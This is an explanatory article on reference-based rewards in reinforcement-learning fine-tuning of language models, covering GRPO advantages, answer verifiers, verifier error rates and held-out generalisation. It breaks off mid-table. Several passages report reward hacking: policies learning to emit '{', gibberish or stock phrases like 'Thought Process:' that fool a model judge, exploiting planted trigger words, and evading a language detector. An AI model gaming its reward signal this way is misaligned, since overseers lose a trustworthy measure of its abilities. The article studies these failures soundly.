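# Reference-based rewards in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and generalisation to held-out tasks

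## How reinforcement learning uses a reference answer

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model, which can already write fluent text, answers a set of prompts. A program scores each answer with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. A reference-based reward comes from comparing the model's answer with a reference answer that the trainers already trust. The reference answer may be a number, a paragraph, a program, the rows a database query returns, or a list of calls to software tools. Trainers hope the model will also improve on problems not covered in training, and the choice of comparison affects whether it does.

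### Two uses of one answer

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The answer is 77. Suppose the trainers also have a worked solution that ends in 77.

They can train the model to reproduce it. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). At each position in the solution, training raises the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss to minimise is

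$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^*$ the worked solution and $\pi_\theta$ the model. The loss covers the wording as well as the arithmetic. A solution that added the primes in another order would also reach 77, but SFT on this one gives it no credit.

Alternatively, the trainers can hide the solution from the model, sample several of its answers, extract the final number from each, and give a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. Any method that reaches 77 receives the same reward. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The name, which Lambert helped to coin, also covers checks such as unit tests, which can pass a program without comparing it with another program.

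Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) write in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* that a reference written by a person or a stronger model can be a poor target for imitation, because it may look nothing like what the model would write itself. Scoring fails on questions the model never gets right, since every answer earns 0 and there is nothing to reinforce. Their method combines the two by giving the model the opening of the reference, letting it finish, and keeping the result if it passes the check. If no attempt passes, the method uses the full reference. On five mathematics benchmarks, it solved 67.33% of problems at least once in twelve tries with a 4-billion-parameter model and 70.00% with an 8-billion-parameter one, the highest rates among the methods they compared.

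The policy is the language model being trained, which gives each possible output $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ given a prompt $x$. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy during training. The reference, or gold answer, is the known good answer $y^*$. A comparison function turns a rollout and a reference into a reward $R(y, y^*)$, and the verifier is the program or model that decides whether the two agree. In this notation, which *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also uses, the goal of training is to find the parameters $\theta$ that maximise the average of $R(y, y^*)$ over the prompts and the policy's outputs.

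Many training runs also keep a starting model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm described below, calls this copy the "reference model", and Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, uses the same phrase for the model right after SFT. Wang and colleagues, however, use "reference" for the gold solution. A method described as reference-free may therefore use no gold answers or no frozen copy, and the reader has to check which.

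### From rewards to updates: GRPO

A reward of 0.4 is hard to interpret alone because it may be the best the policy can manage on a hard prompt or a poor result on an easy one. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward for each prompt as a baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that network and instead samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), then compares each one's reward with the others'.

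The measure is called the advantage. Write $\bar R$ for the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from that mean. The advantage of rollout $i$ is then

$$A_i = (R_i - \bar R)\,/\,\sigma.$$

If four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, their mean reward is 0.5. The deviations from the mean are 0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Their squares average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. Training makes the first rollout more likely and the other three less likely.

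Training pushes down the two rollouts that scored 0.4, even though they earned partial credit, because the group contained a better answer. In a group with rewards 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, the same answer would have an advantage of about +1.41. The advantages also don't depend on the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.41, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, namely 1.73 for the first rollout and −0.58 for the rest. A comparison function that gives answers slightly different rewards because of an irrelevant trait can therefore push the policy as hard as one that separates right answers from wrong ones.

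The advantages then enter the objective that GRPO maximises. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}\big].$$

Papers usually print $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ where this formula has $\pi_{\text{start}}$.

GRPO averages this quantity over the $|y_i|$ tokens in each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group and over the prompts. All tokens in a rollout share its advantage, so the formula does not single out the step where a wrong solution went wrong. Dividing by length also gives each token a smaller gradient in a longer rollout when advantages are equal. In Lambert's example, two answers of four and seven tokens have equal advantages, and the gradient per token is 0.25 in the short answer and 0.14 in the long one.

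The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled the rollout. At the first update after sampling, the two policies are the same, so the ratio is 1. Further updates on the same batch change the current policy, and the clip limits how much the objective can gain from that change. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective gains nothing more from raising a token's probability beyond 20% when the advantage is positive, or from lowering it beyond 20% when the advantage is negative. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch of samples, so the clip had no effect. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, makes 16 updates per batch.

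The last term is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as $r - \log r - 1$, where $r$ is the starting model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero where the two probabilities are equal, about 0.19 where the policy has doubled the token's probability, and about 0.31 where it has halved it. A coefficient $\beta$ (0.04 in that paper) sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy keeps gaining reward while the quality the reward is meant to measure stalls or falls.

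Many recent recipes omit the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Lambert links the trend to longer training runs and to rewards that are less prone to over-optimisation than earlier learned reward models. The second reason depends on the verifier's accuracy. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the correct answer was a particular 12-digit string, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, so a wrong string with the right ending earned full reward.

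The division by $\sigma$ is the most disputed step. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, when rewards are only 0 or 1, the whole update for a prompt equals $\sigma$ times a contrast between the average right rollout and the average wrong one. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.5 when four rollouts are right and 0.33 when one is. It is 0 when all eight are right or all eight are wrong, so such a group contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick calculate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates.

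DAPO discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the worked example would be 0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The multiplier on the contrast then becomes $\sigma^2$, which is 0.25 for the even split and 0.11 for the single success in eight, compared with 0.5 and 0.33 in plain GRPO. This gives the hard prompt less weight relative to the middling one. Lambert considers this a possible drawback, since the policy may have most to learn from a prompt that it solves once in eight tries.

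### Comparison functions

GRPO works the same way wherever the rewards come from. The rewards carry all the information about the task, and the comparison function determines what that information is.

| Comparison function | What it computes | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the final answer equals the reference, otherwise 0 | Correct answers in an unexpected form earn 0 |
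| Model-judged match | A language model's verdict on whether the two agree | The judge's mistakes become rewards |
| Text overlap | The share of words, word sequences or characters in common | A wrong answer may differ by a single word |
| Likelihood of the reference | The probability the policy gives the reference after its own reasoning | Good answers worded differently count for little |
| Program similarity | How closely generated code resembles the reference code | Different code may work equally well |
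| Equality of execution results | Whether both programs or queries produce the same output | Faults that leave this output unchanged go unpunished |
| Match of tool calls | Whether tool names and arguments agree with the reference list | Other calls may do the same job |

Exact match usually applies to only a small part of the rollout. In a typical setup, such as the one in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), a parser splits the output into a reasoning trace and a final answer, and the verifier checks only the answer. Exact match is too strict when references are free text, so *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) has a language model judge the match and uses the judge's confidence to shape the reward. Language models also generated some of the reference answers that paper considers, so those answers may not be known to be correct.

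Likelihood rewards can be computed without a judge. *RLPR* (2025) scores a rollout by the average probability that the model assigns to the reference answer's tokens, given the rollout's reasoning. Multiplying the probabilities instead would lower the scores for longer references. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have an average of 0.9 but a product of only 0.35.

For code, the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, a software-repair system whose rule-based reward compares each generated fix with the reference fix. *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores database queries by the longest run of characters they share with the reference query. It uses graded scores on the grounds that a 0-or-1 reward provides no signal for improving near misses. Graded scores also create differences within groups whose rollouts would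 all get the same 0-or-1 reward, and from which GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. But when every rollout in a group is wrong, the grading rule alone determines their ranking, and GRPO scales small score differences up to the same size as large ones.

*Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to state what a comparison function can teach. If outputs that contain a given type of error receive the same average reward as outputs that do not, training exerts no systematic pressure against that error. The error's frequency can still change by chance, or because the error is linked to some other trait that the reward does detect. This condition applies to every row of the table. For example, a text-overlap reward barely changes when a query contains a wrong join condition, because the right one differs from it by only a few tokens.

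### Execution success and accuracy

Database queries show how two measures with similar names come apart. SQL is the standard language for such queries, and text-to-SQL systems translate ordinary questions into it. An example from Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues asks how many female students are enrolled. The database records gender as `'F'`, and the policy writes:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students WHERE gender = 'Female';
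```

The query runs without error, which is all that execution success requires. But no record matches, so it returns one row containing 0, while the gold query returns the real count. The query is therefore inaccurate, because accuracy requires the output to be correct by the task's measure.

Reward designs differ in how they score a query that runs but returns the wrong result. A reward for the correct result alone gives it 0, the same as a query about tables that do not exist. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) gives 1.0 for the gold result, 0.2 for a query that runs but returns a different result, and 0 for one that fails. *ReEx-SQL* (2025) gives one point for running and another for the right result, so a query that runs but returns the wrong result gets half the execution reward. Because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, even a reward of 0.2 can have a large effect. If the other three queries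 in a group of four all crash, the one that runs gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct query would get in its place.

Comparing results can also give full reward to a flawed query. Suppose the policy correctly filters on `'F'` but first joins in a table of courses that the question does not need. The count is right and the reward is 1, although the query is slower and more likely to break when the database changes. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues simulated GRPO on a toy policy with two kinds of error. Errors that usually changed the result fell from 30% of queries to 0.4%. Join errors that never changed it stayed at their initial 20% after 2,000 steps. The toy policy consists only of two error probabilities, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but does not measure how a language model would behave. In a language model, correcting one kind of error may affect another.

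Whether two results count as the same depends on how they are compared. According to *DualSQL* (2026), the usual benchmark measure turns each result into a set before comparing, which discards row order and duplicates. *DualSQL* proposes a stricter test that looks for a complete matching between the two results and sorts the rows first only if the question does not depend on their order. A policy could therefore gain accuracy on one measure but not the other.

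### Four tests called generalisation

A held-out task is a test item or type of task that was absent from training. Papers use "generalisation" for at least four such tests, which differ greatly in difficulty.

- New items of the same kind: fresh questions from the dataset that supplied the training questions.
- New datasets for the same task: another collection of text-to-SQL questions, with its own databases and its own style of asking.
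- Changed rules or tools: the same questions after the database has switched from `'F'` to `'Female'`, or in a different dialect of SQL, so that a memorised habit now gives the wrong answer.
- Different tasks: mathematics problems, say, or questions about a printed table.

A model could improve on new questions from its training dataset because it has learned that dataset's quirks. Gains on the other tests are progressively harder to explain this way.

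*DeepSeekMath* mixes several of them in one evaluation. Its reinforcement learning used only questions related to two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, with solutions reasoned out in prose. The paper treats those two as in-domain and every other benchmark as "out-of-domain", but the others also test mathematics, some of them in Chinese, so in the terms above they are new datasets for the same task. The model also had to solve problems with a programming tool, which is a change of tools. The trained model beat its starting model on all of these measures, but none of them tested a different task.

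Lambert reports that gains from this kind of training extend to unseen questions and some unseen domains. For example, models that handle images can improve at image tasks after reasoning training on text alone. The finding for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, is weaker. It kept its abilities across a broad set of tests after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, which shows that the training did little damage elsewhere, but not that it improved those other abilities.

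Whether a test is held out also depends on the stage of training. *DeepSeekMath* used a subset of its SFT questions for reinforcement learning and excluded the rest so that the other benchmarks would have no training data in that stage. A benchmark can therefore be new to reinforcement learning but still resemble questions the model trained on during SFT.

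## Checking a final answer against the reference

Even when the reference is only a number, a formula or a short phrase, the verifier has to check whether an answer written differently means the same thing. Some kinds of verifier error harm training far more than others.

### From a rollout to a 0 or 1

Suppose a question asks for the chance that a fair coin lands heads. The reference is 1/2, and a rollout ends with "The probability is 0.5." A rule-based verifier, which is a program made of hand-written rules, scores the rollout in four steps:

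1. It extracts the answer from the place where the prompt told the model to put it, often a box command in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. If there is no box, it may take the last line or the last number. Here it finds "0.5." with the full stop.
2. It normalises the answer by removing spaces, dollar signs and stray punctuation, which leaves "0.5".
3. It compares the result with the reference, first as a string of characters. If that fails, some verifiers compare the two as numbers, within a small tolerance, and then as algebraic expressions.
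4. It returns 1 if any comparison succeeds and 0 otherwise.

A verifier that only compares strings gives this rollout 0, because "0.5" and "1/2" are different strings. An answer of 50% can also fail the numerical comparison if the normaliser deletes the percent sign and leaves 50.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured such failures by rewriting 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning. Four common verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they are meant to handle. The math-verify library had the lowest rate when set to read plain expressions. When set to read LaTeX, it accepted 79.9%, and 93% of its failures came from spaces and punctuation. Both settings accepted 1/2 written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected it with a full stop at the end. Of 20 answers with a percent sign, the LaTeX setting accepted all and the plain setting accepted none. Xin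 doesn't count these rejections as failures because the plain setting isn't meant to handle percent signs, but a policy trained with it would still get a reward of 0 for a correct answer written as 50%.

Rule-based verifiers can also accept wrong answers. One of the four allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejects 1,001 when the reference is 1,000 but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more.

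Policies don't produce all these variants equally often, so Xin's figures are not error rates for training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based verifiers on answers written by language models. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were right, but on average the verifiers accepted only 86% of the right answers. They did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated. *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrongful rejections to ordinary words in the answer or the reference, which are harder to handle than a stray full stop.

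Wrongly rejecting a correct answer does limited harm if other rollouts in the group give the same answer in a form the verifier accepts. GRPO then pushes the policy towards that form, so it learns the formatting the verifier accepts along with the mathematics. But wrongful rejections tend to cluster. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures within groups of eight rollouts, although some of this may reflect hard prompts. If the verifier rejects every correct rollout in a group, the policy learns nothing from having solved the problem.

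### Letting a model judge the match

A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the reference and the answer, usually with the question, and decides whether they agree. It can recognise that 3 hours is 180 minutes without a rule about units. Huang and colleagues applied rules first and used the model to check only the answers the rules had rejected. Training a 7-billion-parameter policy with this hybrid raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and took 25.7% longer. On general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the advantage grew to 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the training answers are hard to check.

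A model used as a verifier can accept nonsense. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on labelled examples, which made it more accurate on a fixed test set. After about 450 training iterations, however, the policy's reward rose sharply while its answers got worse according to GPT-4o, the trusted judge. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier often accepted. In the coin example, "{" could earn the same reward as 1/2. The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6%, barely above the score from using the rules alone.

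Verifiers without this fine-tuning have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" led Llama-3-70B to accept 80.6% of wrong responses on average. In one training run with a judge that had this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became that phrase.

Huang and colleagues had more success with xVerify, a verifier that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning. The average reward it assigned stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout a training run. They suggest that when a verifier does write out its reasoning, a misleading answer can influence that reasoning.

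### *Crossing the Reward Bridge*: one verifier for many subjects

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* applies model-based checking well beyond mathematics. Its main dataset, ExamQA, has 638,000 university-level exam questions in 48 subjects, with expert-written answers. The largest subjects in the test set are basic medicine, law, economics, management and civil engineering. The researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so the policy had to write an answer, and translated everything from Chinese into English.

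Their verifier has 7 billion parameters. To train it, they first ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. This produced 160,000 judged answers, and they fine-tuned the smaller model to reproduce the judge's verdicts. They call it a generative verifier, but like xVerify it outputs its verdict directly, and it receives only the last line of the rollout.

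The verdict can become a reward in two ways. The binary reward is the verdict itself, 1 or 0. The soft reward uses the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_0$ that the verifier gives to the two verdicts:

$$R = \frac{p_1}{p_0+p_1}.$$

If the verifier assigns "match" a probability of 0.6 and "no match" 0.2, the soft reward is 0.75. The researchers tested each reward with GRPO and two related algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO. REINFORCE is the basic method of raising the probability of rewarded outputs, and RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The starting model scored 15.0% on the ExamQA test, and supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers raised its score to 23.1%.

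| Algorithm | Rule-based, binary | 7B verifier, binary | 7B verifier, soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| RLOO | 26.3% | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| GRPO | 22.6% | 25.0% | 30.3% |

With REINFORCE, the verifier accounts for 3.1 points of the improvement over rules, and the soft scores account for another 3.9. The improvement was similar across fields, ranging from 6.2 points in the social sciences to 7.9 in the humanities.

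The gap widened as the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions. Accuracy with the verifier rose from 30.8% to 35.0%, while accuracy with rule-based checking fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, almost back to the starting model's level.

Soft rewards did not improve on binary rewards in school mathematics. With GRPO, the binary reward reached 64.8% and the soft reward 64.0%, compared with 58.9% for the rule-based reward. The verifier's soft scores on mathematics problems were mostly close to 0 or 1, with only 266 of 3,000 sampled scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

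The researchers also tested the RLOO policies, without further training, on what they call seven out-of-distribution benchmarks, though their results list eight:

| Benchmark | Starting model | Rule-based reward | 72B verifier, soft | 7B verifier, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 23 | 25.3 | 37.3 | 32.5 | 37.3 |
| GSM8K | 81.9 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 88.9 |
| MATH500 | 52.6 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Minerva | 15.4 | 26.8 | 25.7 | 28.7 |
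| OlympiadBench | 19.4 | 29.5 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| *Mathematics average* | 38.9 | 49.6 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 22.1 | 26.6 | 27.5 | 26.6 |
| SuperGPQA | 18.1 | 22.7 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.3 | 45.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| *General average* | 26.8 | 31.7 | 34.3 | 34.0 |

Most of the gain did not depend on the better verifier, since the rule-based reward alone produced 10.7 of the 11.7 points on mathematics and 4.9 of the 7.2 on the general tests. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the verifier, because the rule-based reward is binary and the others are soft. ExamQA covers mathematics and the sciences, so these benchmarks are mostly new datasets of familiar kinds of question.

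The ExamQA scores may also be inflated, because the judge that marked the test answers, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was the teacher model for the 7B verifier. A policy that learned to exploit an error shared by both models would appear to improve in training and on the test. The judge agreed with human markers on 92.9% of 500 answers, which is good evidence that it marks ordinary answers reliably, but weaker evidence for answers from a policy trained for a long time against the verifier.

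The verifier's training mattered. When an ordinary 7B model supplied the soft rewards, the policy ended at 10.9% with REINFORCE and 0.3% with RLOO, both below the starting model. The researchers attribute this to underconfidence, since small models may give a correct answer a low probability even when their yes-or-no verdict would be right.

### What random errors do to the reward

The simplest way to model verifier errors is to assume that they strike at random. Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong answer gets 1, and $b$ the false-negative rate, the chance that a right answer gets 0. A right answer then has an expected reward of $1-b$ and a wrong one $a$. The gap between them is

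$$(1-b)-a = 1-a-b.$$

With a perfect verifier the gap is 1. Gupta and Joshi cite one comparison on the MATH-500 benchmark in which a rule-based verifier had $a=0$ and $b=0.104$, and a language-model verifier had $a=0.336$ and $b=0.162$. The gap is 0.896 for the rule-based verifier and 0.502 for the language model.

GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the next step is to see what survives the subtraction. If a share $p$ of the rollouts is right, the average reward is expected to be

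$$p(1-b)+(1-p)a = a+(1-a-b)\,p.$$

Subtracting this gives $(1-a-b)(1-p)$ for a right answer and $-(1-a-b)\,p$ for a wrong one. Without errors, the values would be $1-p$ and $-p$. So random errors shrink both values by the same factor and don't change their signs, as long as $a+b$ is less than 1. When $a+b=1$, the reward carries no information, and above 1 it favours wrong answers. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive these three regimes and confirm the boundary between learning and unlearning by training a model on Python problems with artificial errors.

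GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and here the two kinds of error differ. Rad and colleagues show that the expected difference in advantage between right and wrong answers is

$$\frac{1-a-b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},\qquad q=a+(1-a-b)\,p,$$

where $q$ is the share of rollouts that receive a reward. Take a hard prompt that the policy solves one time in ten. The difference is 3.33 with a perfect verifier. False negatives at a rate of 10% reduce it to 3.14, but false positives at the same rate reduce it to 2.29, because there are nine times as many wrong answers for them to reward. This may partly explain a result that Gupta and Joshi quote from the Python experiments. With $1-a-b$ fixed at 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, against 20.8% with no errors.

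In theory, a policy trained for long enough with random reward errors reaches the same accuracy as one trained without them. Real training runs stop earlier, and models differ in how many errors they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

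### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Random errors reward a different wrong answer each time, so they don't reinforce any particular habit. A systematic error depends on some feature of the output, such as a word or a format, and the policy can learn to produce that feature. The rates $a$ and $b$ then change during training.

A group of eight rollouts might contain one right answer and seven wrong ones, one of which includes a word that always makes the verifier return 1. Both rewarded rollouts get an advantage of 1.73, so training reinforces the word as strongly as the right answer. If the word is easier to learn than the mathematics, it will appear in more rollouts. Once every rollout contains it, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the rewards no longer train the policy to solve the problem.

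In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this kind in a verifier for sums of decimals. In one run, any output containing "Certainly" earned a reward. The policy learned to open with the word and mostly continued to do the arithmetic. In another run the word was "python", and the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. The outcome depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it tended to accompany right or wrong answers.

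A verifier with a lower overall error rate can produce worse training results. When Egashira and colleagues accepted answers within a fixed relative distance of the right one, accuracy stopped improving early, because nearly every rollout passed by about step 50. Accepting errors on only one side of the right answer halved the range of wrong answers that passed and so lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the final result was worse. The one-sided reward seems to have taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

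Systematic false negatives usually did less harm, because a policy earns more reward by avoiding them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and another inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both still learned the arithmetic, after a delay. The exception is a verifier that rejects every answer in some domain, because the policy can't avoid rejection there.

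Wrong references are another source of systematic error, but the error is tied to the question, so the policy can't trigger it at will. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced references with the model's own wrong answers. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

### Exact, noisy and format-only rewards on GSM8K

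*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) compared a reward with random errors to a reward that measures the wrong thing. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model for 80 steps of GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The exact reward checked the answer, and the noisy reward reversed the result of that check 10% of the time. The format-only reward gave 1 to any response that put the required tags around its answer, whether or not the answer was correct. Hou scored all the policies with the exact verifier on 1,319 test questions.

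| Training reward | Accuracy | Format rate | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.3% | 94.2% | – |
| Exact | 44.4% | not given | 1 |
| Noisy, 10% reversed | 42.1% and 45.9% | not given | 2 |
| Format only | 26.0% and 22.5% | 97% | 2 |

One of the two runs with 10% noise scored higher than the exact run and the other scored lower, so the experiment shows no measurable harm from that much noise. With only one exact run, it could not have detected a small effect. At 30% noise, Hou reports results only from a separate validation set after 60 steps, where the two runs achieved 61% and 83% of the gain from the exact reward.

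By Rad and colleagues' formula, 10% noise of this kind cuts GRPO's advantage gap from 2 to 1.6 on a prompt that the policy solves half the time. Hou argues that GRPO cancels the noise exactly, since the noise only shifts and rescales the expected reward, but GRPO normalises the rewards it actually receives, and their spread includes the noise. Hou also suggests, more plausibly for this part of the loss, that the Adam optimiser can offset a uniform reduction in the gradient because it adjusts its steps to the gradient's typical size.

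The format-only policies earned nearly the maximum reward but gained only 16% to 30% as much accuracy as the policy trained with the exact reward. Even that gain may overstate what they learned, because Hou's test samples answers with some randomness, which lowers the starting model's score. On the validation set, the starting model scored 21.4% with sampling but 42.3% when it always chose the most probable next token. Any training that makes a policy less random could therefore raise its sampled score without teaching it mathematics. This could also explain part of the exact reward's gain, since the policy trained with it scored 52.6% on the validation set without sampling, compared with the starting model's 42.3%.

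In a longer, 200-step run with the exact reward, the format rate fell from about 98% to 93% while accuracy more than doubled. Hou nearly missed the gap between format rate and accuracy in the format-only runs because the first version of the validation code reused the training reward and reported a format rate near 100% as accuracy.

### When no rollout matches

When every rollout in a group gets 0, all the advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. With no worked examples in the prompt, Hou's starting model answered 0.08% of questions correctly. At that rate, the chance that all eight rollouts in a group fail is $0.9992^8$, or 99.4%, so a run of 6,400 groups would contain about 40 with at least one success. Adding three worked examples raised accuracy to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups then contained at least one success.

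Trainers can sample more rollouts, or give partial credit so that failed answers differ in reward. If the dataset includes written solutions, they can also use these to help the model find correct answers of its own. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, do this before reinforcement learning. They show the model the first 80% of a human solution as a hint and ask it to solve the problem itself from the beginning. The hint usually omits the final answer, which makes copying harder. They then fine-tune the model on the attempts whose final answer a verifier accepts, together with correct attempts made without a hint. They use only problems that the model originally solved less than a quarter of the time.

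Given 64 attempts at each of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, the model solved 68.6% without hints and 70.8% with them. It solved 5.85% of the problems only with a hint and 3.61% only without one. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the verifier, which could not reliably judge proofs and other open-ended answers.

Wu and colleagues then trained three versions of the model with DAPO, using 64 rollouts per prompt. One version had no extra fine-tuning, one had been fine-tuned only on its own unaided successes, and one had been fine-tuned on both those and its successes with hints. They tested all three on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on a harder set called BeyondAIME.

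| Fine-tuning before DAPO | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 60.5% | 39.8% |
| Unaided successes | 68.3% | 60.8% | 38.3% |
| Unaided and hinted successes | 70.0% | 61.6% | 40.3% |

The hinted version scored highest on all three, beating no fine-tuning by 0.5 to 2.9 points. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt without fine-tuning helped more, adding 3.7 to 6.2 points. The two can be combined, and the hints helped more when there were fewer rollouts, adding 1.3 to 3.8 points at 16 per prompt. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions worked much worse than fine-tuning on either kind of self-written solution, both before and after reinforcement learning.

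## Scoring open-ended text against a reference

The verifiers described so far check whether a short answer means the same as the reference. An email, a summary or a piece of advice has no final answer to extract, and a good response may share few of the reference's words. Trainers can still count the words the two texts share, check the response for the reference's main points, give the reference to a judge that scores the response, or measure how probable the reference is under the policy. Each method suits some kinds of output much better than others.

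### Counting shared word sequences

BLEU began as a measure of machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP):

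$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r,\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the length of the response and $r$ the length of the reference.

If the reference is "The last train to Leeds leaves at nine tonight", a wrong response and a right response that each have nine words, like the reference, both get a brevity penalty of 1.

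| Response | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last train to Leeds leaves at ten tonight | 8/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 0.75 |
| The final service to Leeds leaves at 9 tonight | 6/9 | 3/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 0.33 |

Getting the time wrong lowers the score only a little, while the correct paraphrase loses more than half. If the group contained only these two responses, GRPO would give the wrong answer an advantage of +1 and the right one −1. A looser paraphrase that shared no four-word run with the reference would score 0, unless the program smooths the counts. The response "The last train leaves at nine" is also correct, but it has only six words and so receives a brevity penalty of 0.61.

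Extra references help with paraphrases because BLEU accepts an n-gram that occurs in any reference. Still, the example shows that BLEU can rank two sentences in the wrong order. Experiments can test whether this happens often enough to spoil training on longer responses.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Earlier attempts to train models on BLEU were unstable and produced worse text. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tried again with current models, and first checked how well BLEU predicts human preferences. They took about 900 instructions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' responses. Other language models wrote the references. They compared BLEU with two reward models, which are networks trained on human preference data to score a response without a reference.

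| Rule for picking the better response | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| The longer one | 65.1% |
| Higher BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
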